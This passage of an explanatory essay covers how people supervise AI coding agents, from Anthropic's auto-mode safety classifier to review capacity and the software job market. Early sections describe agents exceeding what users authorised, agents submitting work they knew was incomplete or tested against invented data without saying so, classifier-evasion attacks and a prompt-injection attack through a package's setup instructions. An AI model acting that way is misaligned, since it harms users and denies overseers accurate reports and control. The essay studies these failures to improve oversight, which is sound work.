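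The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person.

The classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

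In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR", and the agent might then overwrite the code's shared history. The request is related to that action but doesn't authorize it. People make the same mistake with vague instructions, though a colleague who was unsure could ask.

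Anthropic has since published better results on other tests. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers. In a separate exercise, the safety company Apollo Research designed attacks to get past the classifier. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These figures come from different sets of actions, so they don't show that the miss rate for overeager agents has fallen below 17%.

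The testers would have added little as a second check on the classifier. They refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, or about 5%. Someone less tired, who sees only one prompt a day, might do much better, but Anthropic didn't test that.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. A model graded the harm, and Anthropic benefits if customers trust auto mode.

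### Willison's objection

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he points out that an 89% success rate still lets 11% of dangerous actions through, and he is more worried about deliberate attacks than accidents. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Anthropic reports that an outside company it hired tested 720 such attacks against its models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Willison wants more independent confirmation.

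He also describes an attack that he doubts any classifier could stop. A software package's instructions tell the agent to run a command that fetches some files before running the tests. The command looks like ordinary setup, and nothing in its text or the user's request reveals that the program it downloads steals the user's data.

Resilient Cyber quotes Willison's earlier objection that AI-based protections are "non-deterministic by nature". They can give different answers to similar cases, while a system that blocks all internet connections blocks them every time. He would rather run agents where they can't reach anything they could damage or leak, much as Stripe does with its isolated machines.

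Isolation has limits too, because an agent sometimes needs the internet or a live system to do its job. But isolation and the classifier work well together. Isolation reduces *L*, the damage a mistake can do, and the classifier stops many of the mistakes that could still do harm. Anthropic tells people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. For the billing repair, a developer could give the agent only a test-mode key, leave auto mode on, and personally approve the one command that changes real invoices.

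### Learning when a developer wants to be asked

Auto mode applies much the same standard to everyone, but developers differ in how often they want to hear from an agent. For *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 people who used coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two preferred it to do so only when something risky or unexpected happened. Thirteen were concerned about subtle bugs getting through review, and twelve about losing their own understanding of the code. The sample is too small to show what most developers want, but it suggests that a single setting won't suit everyone.

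Hedwig is a coding agent that adjusts to the person using it. It scores each proposed action based on what the developer has previously approved, rejected and corrected, as well as the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how much other code it could break. Depending on the score, Hedwig goes ahead silently, goes ahead and mentions the action in a summary, or stops to ask. Three rejected edits to one file make it more cautious there, while five approvals elsewhere make it less cautious. The developer can also set fixed rules, such as never touching a certain folder, which the software enforces regardless of the score.

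Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small tasks with 11 edits in total, using invented histories for a cautious developer and a relaxed one. An AI judge decided that the cautious developer would want to be asked about four of the edits. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, which had the developer's preferences in a written file, asked about only two. For the relaxed developer, who needed no questions, Hedwig asked four questions and Claude Code asked none. No real developers took part, so the comparison shows that the method can work but not whether people would like it.

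Approval fatigue could be a problem for any system that learns from approvals. If a tired developer approves 97% of prompts without reading them, the agent may treat the approvals as a sign of trust and ask less often. Hedwig partly guards against this by also recording how carefully the developer reviews changes. It could learn more from the mistakes that people find later, since those show which approvals were wrong.

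### Obstacles that agents leave out

An agent that doesn't stop to ask can still mention a problem when it finishes. Under the rule for asking, it should nearly always do so, because one more line in a report takes only a few seconds to read. But agents don't always do it. Trinh and colleagues sorted agents' failures into three broad classes. In one class, 45% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures were cases where it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work anyway. Someone who saw only the finished work might not have known that anything was missing.

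An omission like this is harder to catch than a bad question because the supervisor sees nothing to respond to. Suppose the agent can't find the file of sample replies from the bank, so it makes some up and tests the billing repair against those. It truthfully reports that all tests pass, and a reviewer who trusts the report will approve the change. If the agent also said that it had invented the samples, the reviewer could supply the real ones before the repaired code charged anyone.

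Supervisors can ask for this information. A specification can require the agent to end its report with a list of what it couldn't find, couldn't run or had to assume, and a program can reject a report without one. The agent may still leave something out, so the check should also use evidence that the agent didn't write. For the billing repair, a log of the files the tests opened would show that they didn't open the bank's samples.

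## How many agents one person can supervise

A developer who supervises several agents has to answer all their questions and check all the work that needs checking in one working day. Long before coding agents existed, economists studied a similar problem in human organizations, asking how many workers one expert can help.

### Experts who handle the exceptions

*Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) describes a firm in which production workers learn to solve the common, easy problems and pass the harder ones to specialists. At a help desk, for instance, junior staff reset passwords and send unusual faults to an engineer. This suits work where nobody can tell in advance who will be able to solve a problem, because the worker tries first and the expert doesn't have to handle routine cases.

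Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a version of this model with a simple rule for the size of a team:

*h* × *n* × (1 − *z*) = 1

Here *n* is the number of workers one expert can help, *z* is the share of problems a worker can solve alone, and *h* is the time the expert spends on each request divided by the time a worker spends on a task. If *h* is 0.1 and workers solve 80% of problems alone, one expert can help 50 workers. That number rises to 100 if workers solve 90% alone, and to 500 if they solve 98%.

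A firm needs fewer experts per worker when its workers know more or when asking for help takes less time. The experts who remain earn more because they can apply what they know to many tasks. *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2006) found that hierarchies of workers and experts make pay more unequal than it would be if everyone worked alone.

### When the workers are AI

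Ide and Talamàs add AI agents that can do whatever a person with the same knowledge can do, including answering other workers' questions. The effect on human experts depends on how much the agents know.

If the agents know only as much as ordinary workers did, they make routine work cheap. Demand then rises for people who can solve the problems the agents can't, and the best of the former workers become experts. The most knowledgeable people always gain, while the least knowledgeable lose unless the AI is good enough. If the agents know as much as experts did, they make expert help cheap too, and the least knowledgeable experts go back to routine work. The most and least knowledgeable people then both gain. In both cases, people who know about as much as the AI lose.

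In the model, an expert's pay for supervising agents is the number of agents multiplied by the gap between the share of problems the expert can solve and the share the agents can solve. Suppose a solved problem is worth $100, the expert can solve 90% of problems, and each request for help takes the expert half as long as a task. If agents solve 42.5% of problems, the expert can help about 3.5 of them and earns about $165 in the time a task takes, after paying for the agents. If agents solve 85%, the expert can help about 13 of them but earns only about $67, less than the $90 from working alone, because the expert can solve few problems that the agents can't.

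At that point, only someone who can solve more than about 92% of problems would do better by supervising agents than by working alone. As agents improve, each supervisor can oversee more of them, but fewer people know enough to supervise them usefully.

These results assume that computing power is plentiful compared with people's time, but that there is still more work than people and agents together can do, so everyone has a job. In an extension where there is more computing power than work for it to do, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. The results also assume that the AI can't solve every problem. If it could, introducing it would make even the most knowledgeable people worse off.

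The model also ranks everyone on one scale, so an expert can solve everything an agent can and more. In *The Turing Valley* (2024), by contrast, people and AI each know things the other doesn't, and together they can solve problems that neither could solve alone. This fits code review better, since AI reviewers tend to find more of the severe bugs and people notice more about maintainability. Human time still limits the number of teams.

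### Adding the cost of checking

In the team-size rule, a worker who can't solve a problem knows it and asks for help, so the expert never has to check finished work. Coding agents often guess without noticing, so a supervisor has to review results as well as answer questions. A rough formula, meant only as an illustration, includes both:

tasks per day = *T* / (*s* × *r* + *e* × *h*)

*T* is the supervisor's working hours, *s* the share of tasks reviewed, *r* the hours per review, *e* the share of tasks in which the agent escalates something, and *h* the hours per escalation. The table assumes an 8-hour day, 15 minutes per review and 30 minutes per escalation. Its last column shows how many agents one supervisor could keep busy if each task took an agent an hour.

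| Tasks reviewed | Tasks escalated | Tasks per day | Agents kept busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 27 | 3 |
| 100% | 2% | 31 | 4 |
| 20% | 10% | 80 | 10 |
| 20% | 2% | 133 | 17 |

In the first row, the supervisor spends an average of 18 minutes on each task, 15 of them on review. Even a sharp fall in escalations therefore adds little capacity while a person reviews everything, but it matters more once the team reviews only a fifth of the work. If nobody reviewed anything, cutting escalations from 10% to 2% would raise capacity fivefold, from 160 tasks a day to 800, as in the economists' rule.

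The number of tasks is a more useful measure of what one person can supervise than the number of agents. If an agent finished each task in 15 minutes instead of an hour, a supervisor who reviewed every task, and needed more than 15 minutes for each, couldn't keep up with even one agent. Faster agents reduce the number of agents a person can oversee, even though the person can still review the same number of tasks.

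The formula leaves out the time it takes to set goals. If the supervisor spends ten minutes writing a specification for each task, capacity falls from 27 tasks a day to 17 in the first row, and from 133 to 35 in the last. A team that has nearly stopped reviewing code would then spend most of its supervisory time on planning, much as StrongDM's engineers do. It could save some of that time by reusing one specification for many similar tasks, as Meta does with its runbooks.

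It also leaves out the time spent fixing mistakes. Wang counts the hours people spend fixing bad code as part of the time review takes, because shorter reviews don't help if the hours saved go into repairs. If 1% of tasks in the last row of the table lead to a fault that takes someone six hours to fix, capacity drops from 133 tasks a day to 67.

Tasks also vary in size. InfoQ's *Rootly Drops Small PR Rule as Agentic AI Changes Code Review Economics* reports that Rootly used to limit each change to a few hundred lines. When agents split a feature into several small changes, comments on one change often depended on decisions in another, and reviewers had to piece the feature together across browser tabs. Rootly now accepts whole features in one change. An AI reviewer first works out what users would notice if the change had a bug, which gives the human reviewer a place to start. This may well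 save time, but the reviewer could also check only the places the AI flagged, as the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment did.

### Why waits grow near full capacity

The formula gives the most a person could do if they were busy every minute. Nobody can work at that limit without a growing backlog, because work arrives unevenly and some reviews take much longer than others. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and work that arrives at random, the average wait before a review starts is

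*r* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

where *r* is the average time per review and *u* is the share of working time for which the reviewer is busy. With 15-minute reviews, the waits are:

| Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 15 minutes |
| 80% | 1 hour |
| 90% | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 95% | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| 99% | About 25 working hours |

A supervisor who is busy 95% of the time instead of 90% does about 6% more work, but the wait more than doubles. A supervisor who wants waits of around an hour should plan for about 21 tasks a day, not 27. Real queues differ from this model. Starting ten agents together at nine o'clock lengthens waits, while answering urgent questions first shortens the most important ones.

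Delay also affects when an agent should ask its supervisor a question. A question that takes five minutes to answer may wait behind two hours of reviews, and meanwhile the supervisor may start another agent, which later adds to the same queue.

People can shorten a queue of work awaiting review by reading less carefully. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that companies will similarly use unchecked work instead of waiting for someone to check it. They will be under pressure to do so because the cost of having an agent do a task keeps falling, while the cost of checking it rises as expert time becomes scarcer.

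### What happened when a company doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 changes at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged changes per engineer within a year. The average active developer went from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a larger rise than Meta's 51%.

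The company produced 3.1 times as many changes as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that reviewers commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half of all changes. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

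If these figures cover roughly the same period, each reviewer commented on about a tenth more changes than before. The number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. He et al. similarly found that the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. In terms of the capacity formula, the company reduced the share of tasks it reviewed and probably also the time per review.

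The simplest explanation is that people had limited attention, although automated reviewers may also have made comments that people would otherwise have written.

Reverts didn't rise as a share of changes, and developers didn't revert a larger share of their work after they started using AI. This suggests the missing human reviews hadn't been preventing many of the faults that lead to reverts. But the total number of reverts rose because there were three times as many changes, and the revert rate doesn't show whether code has become harder to maintain.

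Human review at the company didn't get faster either. After the goal was set, changes labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Late in the study, the company began letting some changes merge with automatic approval, which shortened the wait for those changes.

He and colleagues can't say exactly how much of the increase came from AI, since developers chose when to adopt it. They estimate that AI led developers to make between about 1.5 and 2.09 times as many changes. The company paid for AI tools without usage limits and had many new codebases, where the gains were largest, so other companies may see smaller gains.

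### More code than finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub who had adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Developers who used autocomplete, agents they worked alongside, and agents that worked alone made 180% more commits than they would have without any of these tools. They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases.

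Demirer and colleagues explain this gap by the stages that still need people, such as reviewing changes and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. As an illustration, suppose a single stage of production depends equally on code (*C*) and human effort (*H*), with both starting at 1:

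output = (½ × *C*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from an elasticity of 0.25. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26%. To raise it much further, the company would have to add people, make their time more productive or let AI take over part of their stage.

The study is weaker evidence about supervision in particular, because the human stages include deciding what to build and when to release it. The figures therefore don't show how much of the gap comes from review. A release can also contain more improvements than it used to. Most of the data comes from public code, which excludes much of the software businesses write for themselves.

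Anthropic has gone furthest in raising the volume of changes. According to Wang, the number merged each day into the company's main shared codebase, which is separate from Claude Code's, rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. At 15 minutes per change, review would have taken about 78 people working full time in May and about 940 in September. Many of the changes may be small, and their number is a poor measure of how much useful software the company gained. But the company could hardly have hired reviewers fast enough to keep up with a twelvefold increase in four months.

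### Fatigue and divided attention

The capacity formula assumes that the last review of the day takes as long and catches as many faults as the first. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. They interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. They asked some survey respondents how reviewing had changed since colleagues began writing code with AI.

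| Change in reviewing | Agreed, or said more | Disagreed, or said less |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping up is harder | 56% | 22% |
| Review is more mentally draining | 56% | 24% |
| I have less patience and focus for it | 53% | 19% |
| My reviews are less thorough than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
| I feel pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |

The typical respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review, compared with 2.6 hours for Google's developers in the mid-2010s. The companies and samples differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of AI. Only 9% of those invited responded, and people who found review a burden may have been more likely to do so.

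Reviewers used to read a change less closely if its author had a good record, and losing that shortcut accounts for some of the added effort. One interviewee said that every change now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's, because the reviewer can't tell how much of it the author has checked. Another complained of coaching a colleague's agent through review comments while the colleague just passed messages along. Both problems make each review take longer, even if the code is no worse.

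Most respondents who used AI for review said it made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%), but they reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't use it. Newman and colleagues think overloaded people may be more likely to turn to AI. One interviewee built an agent to collect and rank comments from several changes after realizing he could spend eight hours a day on reviews alone, but he still goes through the comments one by one.

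These studies mostly concern people reviewing colleagues' changes. People running several agents also have to remember what each one is doing and recover their place after every interruption. If each switch between agents takes three minutes and each task needs two switches, the figure in the first row of the capacity table falls from 27 tasks a day to 20.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) offers indirect evidence about heavier users. It examined code from 224 organizations involved in AI and found that people other than the author reviewed less than 30% of the changes by "fleet operators", presumably developers who run many agents. In early 2024, the share was about 50%, already below the 80% typical of changes without signs of AI. The figures show that colleagues checked less of this group's work, but not whether the operators themselves were tired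 or inattentive.

Turkovic, a software consultant who supervises agents, says that by Thursday people approve things they would have caught on Monday, and that companies need fewer decisions per person rather than more people. This is one practitioner's opinion, but it fits Anthropic's finding that paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that this decline can set in unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through. A team could measure it by planting known faults in its review queue and comparing how many its reviewers catch in the morning and late in the afternoon.

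### Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo's driverless taxis seem to show that one person can oversee far more machines than these figures suggest. When a car's software has low confidence about what to do, such as how to get past a blocked lane, it can request help from a remote assistant. The assistant answers or suggests a path, but the car keeps control of the driving. In February 2026, Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

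This ratio counts only the people on duty at any one time. Filling one position around the clock takes just over four people working 40 hours a week, so Waymo would need to employ roughly 290 assistants, or about one for every ten cars, not counting mechanics or roadside crews. A software team that works only during the day doesn't need the extra staff, but nobody is available to help an agent that gets stuck at night.

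A larger difference is that assistants mainly answer questions and don't have to review and approve each finished trip. The share of tasks reviewed in the capacity formula is therefore close to zero, and the questions are usually short. If the assistants were busy half the time, the average car would need about 42 seconds of help an hour. A 15-minute code review takes more than 20 times as long.

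Questions about driving are also easier to hand to a stranger than questions about software. Any trained remote assistant can often see from the car's cameras whether a lane is blocked, but only someone who knows the business can decide whether the billing system should charge a customer again. Bad driving also tends to show quickly, while a billing fault can cost customers money for months before anyone notices.

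Waymo's cars also do much the same job on every trip, so the company can judge the driving system from its record over millions of miles. Meta's most trusted runbooks are the closest equivalent in software. One person might well oversee dozens of agents doing work like that, but would need to set aside part of an afternoon for the double-charge repair.

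## Whether the supervisory jobs will last and who can fill them

If one person can oversee dozens of agents doing routine work, a company needs fewer people for that work, unless it finds much more of it to do. Agents may also learn to do the overseeing. Anyone deciding whether to learn programming, or whether to hire and train a beginner, has to guess whether the amount of work will grow enough to keep people employed and whether agents will learn to supervise it.

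### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), two Princeton computer scientists, argue in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that the jobs will last. They divide software work into deciding what to build, executing the design and code, and delivering a result that someone has tested and will answer for. They argue that AI reduces only the work of execution. For the billing bug, execution means writing the repair. Someone still has to decide whether to charge again when the bank doesn't reply, and someone has to answer to customers who pay twice.

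They point out that coding was never the bottleneck, and cite a 2019 paper in which coding took between 9% and 61% of developers' time, depending on the study. If agents made coding instant, a developer who spends 9% of the week on it would get about 10% more done, and one who spends 61% would get about 2.6 times as much done. Either gain would come only once, because a better agent can't save more coding time when coding already takes none.

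Decisions are hard to hand over to agents because they depend on what users need, what the market wants and what the organization cares about. Agents will take over some decisions, but competitors can delegate the same ones, so those decisions stop giving anyone an advantage and people move on to harder ones. Software also keeps getting more complex, so Narayanan and Kapoor see no limit to this process. They also think today's agents are too unreliable for a team to release critical code it hasn't tested and understood. They expect engineers to work somewhat like crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting.

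Narayanan and Kapoor also expect cheaper software to create demand for much more of it. Employment rises only if the amount of software grows faster than the human time per piece falls. If agents halve that time, people have to want more than twice as much software. Past growth supports their expectation, since programming jobs in the US grew from almost none around 1950 to millions while programming became far easier. But they note that in a study by Demirer and colleagues, developers published more mobile apps, yet people didn't use apps any more than before. They think demand from businesses can grow more, because businesses can still turn many manual processes into software.

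### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Several companies have announced layoffs that they or the press attributed to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor looked into such stories and found other causes every time:

- Block: The payments company cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, and its founder, Jack Dorsey, credited AI. It had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. A data scientist who turned down a 75% raise to stay reported "very limited gains in productivity" from AI.
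- Snap: The company cut about 1,000 jobs in April, mainly citing AI. An activist investor had been demanding lower costs, and 150 of the cuts fell on various roles in one division, augmented reality, instead of on programmers across the company.
- Intuit: The press linked 3,000 cuts in May to the company's deals with AI firms. Its chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI."

Official filings show the same pattern. New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether automation was a reason. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had said yes, and its layoffs accounted for 46 of about 25,000 affected workers. Companies may underreport automation, and the rule covers only one state. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, compared with 2% because of AI they were already using.

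That survey can also be read more pessimistically. People whose employers cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work have still lost their jobs, even if AI turns out not to be able to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept research showing that AI reduces employment mainly through slower hiring, because firing people is expensive and the employer loses their knowledge. If so, a lack of AI layoffs is weak evidence that AI isn't reducing the number of jobs.

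### The case that supervision comes next

Agents already do parts of the supervisory work of setting goals, reviewing changes and deciding what to escalate. AI reviewers approve changes at several companies, and a classifier selects which changes a person must see. Anthropic's Claude Tag, an agent that works in a company's chat channels, can watch for bug reports, write fixes and notify the engineer who last worked on the code. Someone has to tell it to watch the channel, but nobody has to assign it each bug. A member of the product's team told Willison that Claude Tag lands 65% of the changes from Anthropic's product engineers.

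One view is that people keep only the decisions agents can't make yet. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel then expects automated AI research to produce, by 2030, AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, including those who now supervise agents.

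Part of Patel's evidence comes from AI companies. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic, concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay in June, while Claude's share of the work was still rising.

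Patel also cites mathematics, where AI went from solving high school problems to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI has shown very little ability to ask powerful new questions. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less, because a researcher can measure whether a new method makes training more efficient.

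This reply works less well for the supervision of business software. A company can measure whether an AI reviewer catches known bugs, so agents will probably keep getting better at review. It has no comparable score for deciding whether the system should risk losing a renewal or risk charging a customer twice. Patel's forecast covers such judgments only through its second step, in which automated research produces AI that is better at everything. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all office work, arguing that current models still lack basic learning abilities.

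Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that second step will happen so soon. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), he gave about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, put the chance above 50%. Erdil sees too little evidence that better AI could keep speeding up AI research for long on a fixed supply of computing power. His median date for full automation is 2040, so even his slower forecast has it arriving within the career of someone who starts work now.

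### Better at the work, or wanted in it

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument could hold even if Patel is right, because they give two separate reasons for keeping people. The first is that people are currently better than agents at judging what to build and whether it is fit to release. The second is that, if this stops being true, society can still choose to keep people accountable through norms, law and policy. A forecast about what AI can do addresses the first reason, but it doesn't settle whether customers, courts and employers will want a person in charge anyway.

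Companies' choices so far suggest that the preference for a person is weak for routine work. Vercel and Mirage stopped requiring a person to approve low-risk changes once they trusted the AI's judgment, and Anthropic replaced most approval prompts with a classifier. In these cases people had mainly been there to catch mistakes. The companies kept human approval for changes involving things like logins, security and customer data, perhaps because outsiders want a named person there or because people are still better at spotting the dangers. No one can tell which until a company finds AI reviewers clearly better on those changes and keeps the human approver anyway.

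The need for someone to be accountable also protects fewer jobs than it may seem to. Legal responsibility rarely requires anyone to read the code, so one person can be responsible for a lot of it. Unlike a crane operator, who has to be at the controls, an engineer at Meta can be responsible for a runbook that makes hundreds of changes a day.

Critics also doubt that companies will keep paying for people if a cheaper competitor does without them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that stories of unsupervised agents deleting company databases spread because such carelessness is unusual, and that these stories remind others to be careful. They admit that nobody has good data on whether careless use is becoming more common. They also note that automation eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator. That exception fits awkwardly with their crane analogy, because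 elevator operators ran a machine for other people until it could run without an operator.

### Employment, vacancies and pay

Recent US data shows growing demand for experienced developers and shrinking opportunities for beginners. The machine-written DoNews brief *AI兴起推动美国高级软件开发岗增长15%* (2026) gives figures from the job site Indeed, and Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports the same overall rise. Lichtenberg's *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do* (2026) covers research by the Burning Glass Institute and Girls Who Code. The blogger Haldar cites a paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI.

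| Measure | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Software job postings since February 2025 | Up about 15% | DoNews |
| Hiring across the economy over the same period | Down 7% | DoNews |
| Employment of young developers | Down about 20% | Tech Times UK |
| Employment at ages 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed | Down about 16% | Haldar |
| Postings for beginner developers over four years | Down 27% | Lichtenberg |

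Senior roles made up 71% of the growth in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026, and pay for senior developers jumped. This fits the prediction of Ide and Talamàs's model that people who know more than the agents will gain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that developer employment will grow 10% from 2025 to 2035, or only about 1% a year, adding about 175,000 jobs.

Demand for engineers looks weaker at technology companies. Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the tech job market*, tracks openings at more than 9,000 of them and found that demand for engineers had stalled by November, although the technology job market as a whole was growing fast. Demand for product managers, who decide what a product should do, was growing, as one would expect if people who can make those decisions have become scarcer than people who can code. The stall doesn't necessarily contradict the Indeed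 figures, since most software engineers work in other industries.

Even experienced people don't all benefit. Orosz (2026) interviewed more than 50 hiring managers, engineers and engineering leaders. Many experienced applicants never heard back, and recruiters had given up on unsolicited applications because their inboxes were full of AI-written ones. People with certain skills were in strong demand. Personal contacts mattered more than ever, which doesn't help people looking for a first job.

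### Interest rates and over-hiring

The job market for software engineers changed for reasons besides AI. According to the venture investor Tunguz, the number of US software engineers grew from 3.2 million in 2010 to 4.7 million in 2022, a period when interest rates were mostly near zero and investors would fund growth that might pay off only years later. The technology job market was the strongest ever in the last two years of that period. The Federal Reserve then raised rates, and employment shrank in 2023 and 2024, before coding agents were in wide use.

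The figures therefore depend on their starting dates. The 27% fall in beginner postings covers about four years, so it starts near the top of the boom. The 15% rise in all software postings starts in early 2025, after the contraction. If postings had fallen from 100 to 60, a 15% rise would bring them back only to 69.

Comparing young workers with older ones removes some of these effects, but not all. Workers enter the 22-to-25 group mostly by getting a first job, and leave it within four years by getting older. A hiring freeze, whatever its cause, can therefore shrink the group quickly without anyone being fired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' comparison with less exposed jobs allows for an economy-wide slump, but a slump specific to technology could still look like an effect of AI.

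According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Federal Reserve economists found that employment of people with coding skills is still growing, but by an estimated 3 percentage points a year less than it would have without AI. Over three years, that leaves employment roughly 9% lower than it would have been. The estimate leaves out people who left to work for themselves, so the true loss may be smaller. It also covers the period since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the same year that interest rates began to rise, so the effects of AI and higher rates are hard to separate. Higher rates probably explain much of the initial fall in job postings. They are a weaker explanation for why senior postings have recovered while beginners still struggle, and AI may well be part of the reason.

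### New jobs built around agents

There is less evidence of new jobs whose main purpose is supervising agents. AI-related positions made up 37% of the growth in Indeed's software postings, but that category probably includes people who build AI products. Most people who supervise agents at Stripe, Meta and Anthropic are still called engineers.

Harness engineering, the design of the software and instructions around an agent, is the closest thing to a new occupation. Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026), based on a June retreat for senior technologists and executives in Switzerland, calls it an emerging discipline. In one experiment it describes, agents using a standard tool that flags badly structured code fixed under half of the problems. They fixed about 90% when the harness turned the tool's output into step-by-step instructions.

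Participants didn't agree on who should be responsible for the harness. A shared harness decays if nobody maintains it, but a separate team could become a bottleneck for everyone else. The best teams already give agents part of this job, which is the newest supervisory one, rather than writing harnesses by hand. They let agents fail and have them reflect on each session and propose improvements, which people then prune.

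Participants at the retreat also heard that teams now track the time spent producing code separately from the time spent waiting for decisions. Developers were producing far more, but the total time to finish a piece of work hadn't fallen because of delays in making decisions. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the present, but it can't show whether people will still be making those decisions in five years.

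### How reviewers learned to review

People used to learn to recognize bad code by writing it themselves. A developer whose own change once double-charged a customer is more likely to ask about customers with two subscriptions. Participants in several sessions at the Thoughtworks retreat independently feared an apprenticeship crisis. If senior engineers work only with agents, junior engineers lose the practice that develops judgment and a sense of what goes wrong in live software.

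Dubey (2026), in *Developer's Job When AI Agents Write the Code*, describes the same problem at a small agency that builds WordPress plugins. Agents there write first drafts, trace bugs and run routine checks across many screens. People decide what to build, try the result in a browser and take responsibility for releasing it. Dubey observes that people used to learn how to do these tasks by doing the work that agents have taken over.

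No single company has much reason to train beginners. An engineer may get more done by running several agents than by spending the afternoon teaching, and a beginner who becomes good can leave for a competitor. Thoughtworks recommends having groups work through a task together and adding checkpoints where people show what they have learned. Both take time from experienced engineers, who already have the least to spare.

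The seriousness of the problem depends partly on which forecast is right. If Patel is right, companies may never need today's beginners as senior reviewers. If full automation comes in 2040, a 22-year-old starting now will be 36, and companies will have needed new senior engineers for most of those years. A company that wrongly expects fast automation can't train ten years' worth of engineers in a few months, which is a worse problem than having wasted some training because automation came sooner than expected.

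### What students understood of their own code

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who supervise an agent understand the code it writes. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe, with a board of 25 squares. Half used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that offered only general advice and snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

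After working for up to 50 minutes, the students answered 12 questions about their own code without looking at it. They then had 20 minutes to extend the game, for example by adding a reset button. Everyone used the limited chatbot for this part, which nobody knew about beforehand.

Students who used the agent did the first task faster and more accurately than those who used a chatbot, but scored much lower on questions about their code. The gap was more than 0.8 standard deviations, which means the average chatbot user understood their code better than roughly four fifths of the agent users. Most of the agent group's advantage disappeared when they had to extend the game without the agent. They still did slightly better because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

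Students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, which was still below the chatbot group's average. Those who let edits go through automatically averaged 62%. These two groups had only six or seven students each, and the first group knew more to begin with.

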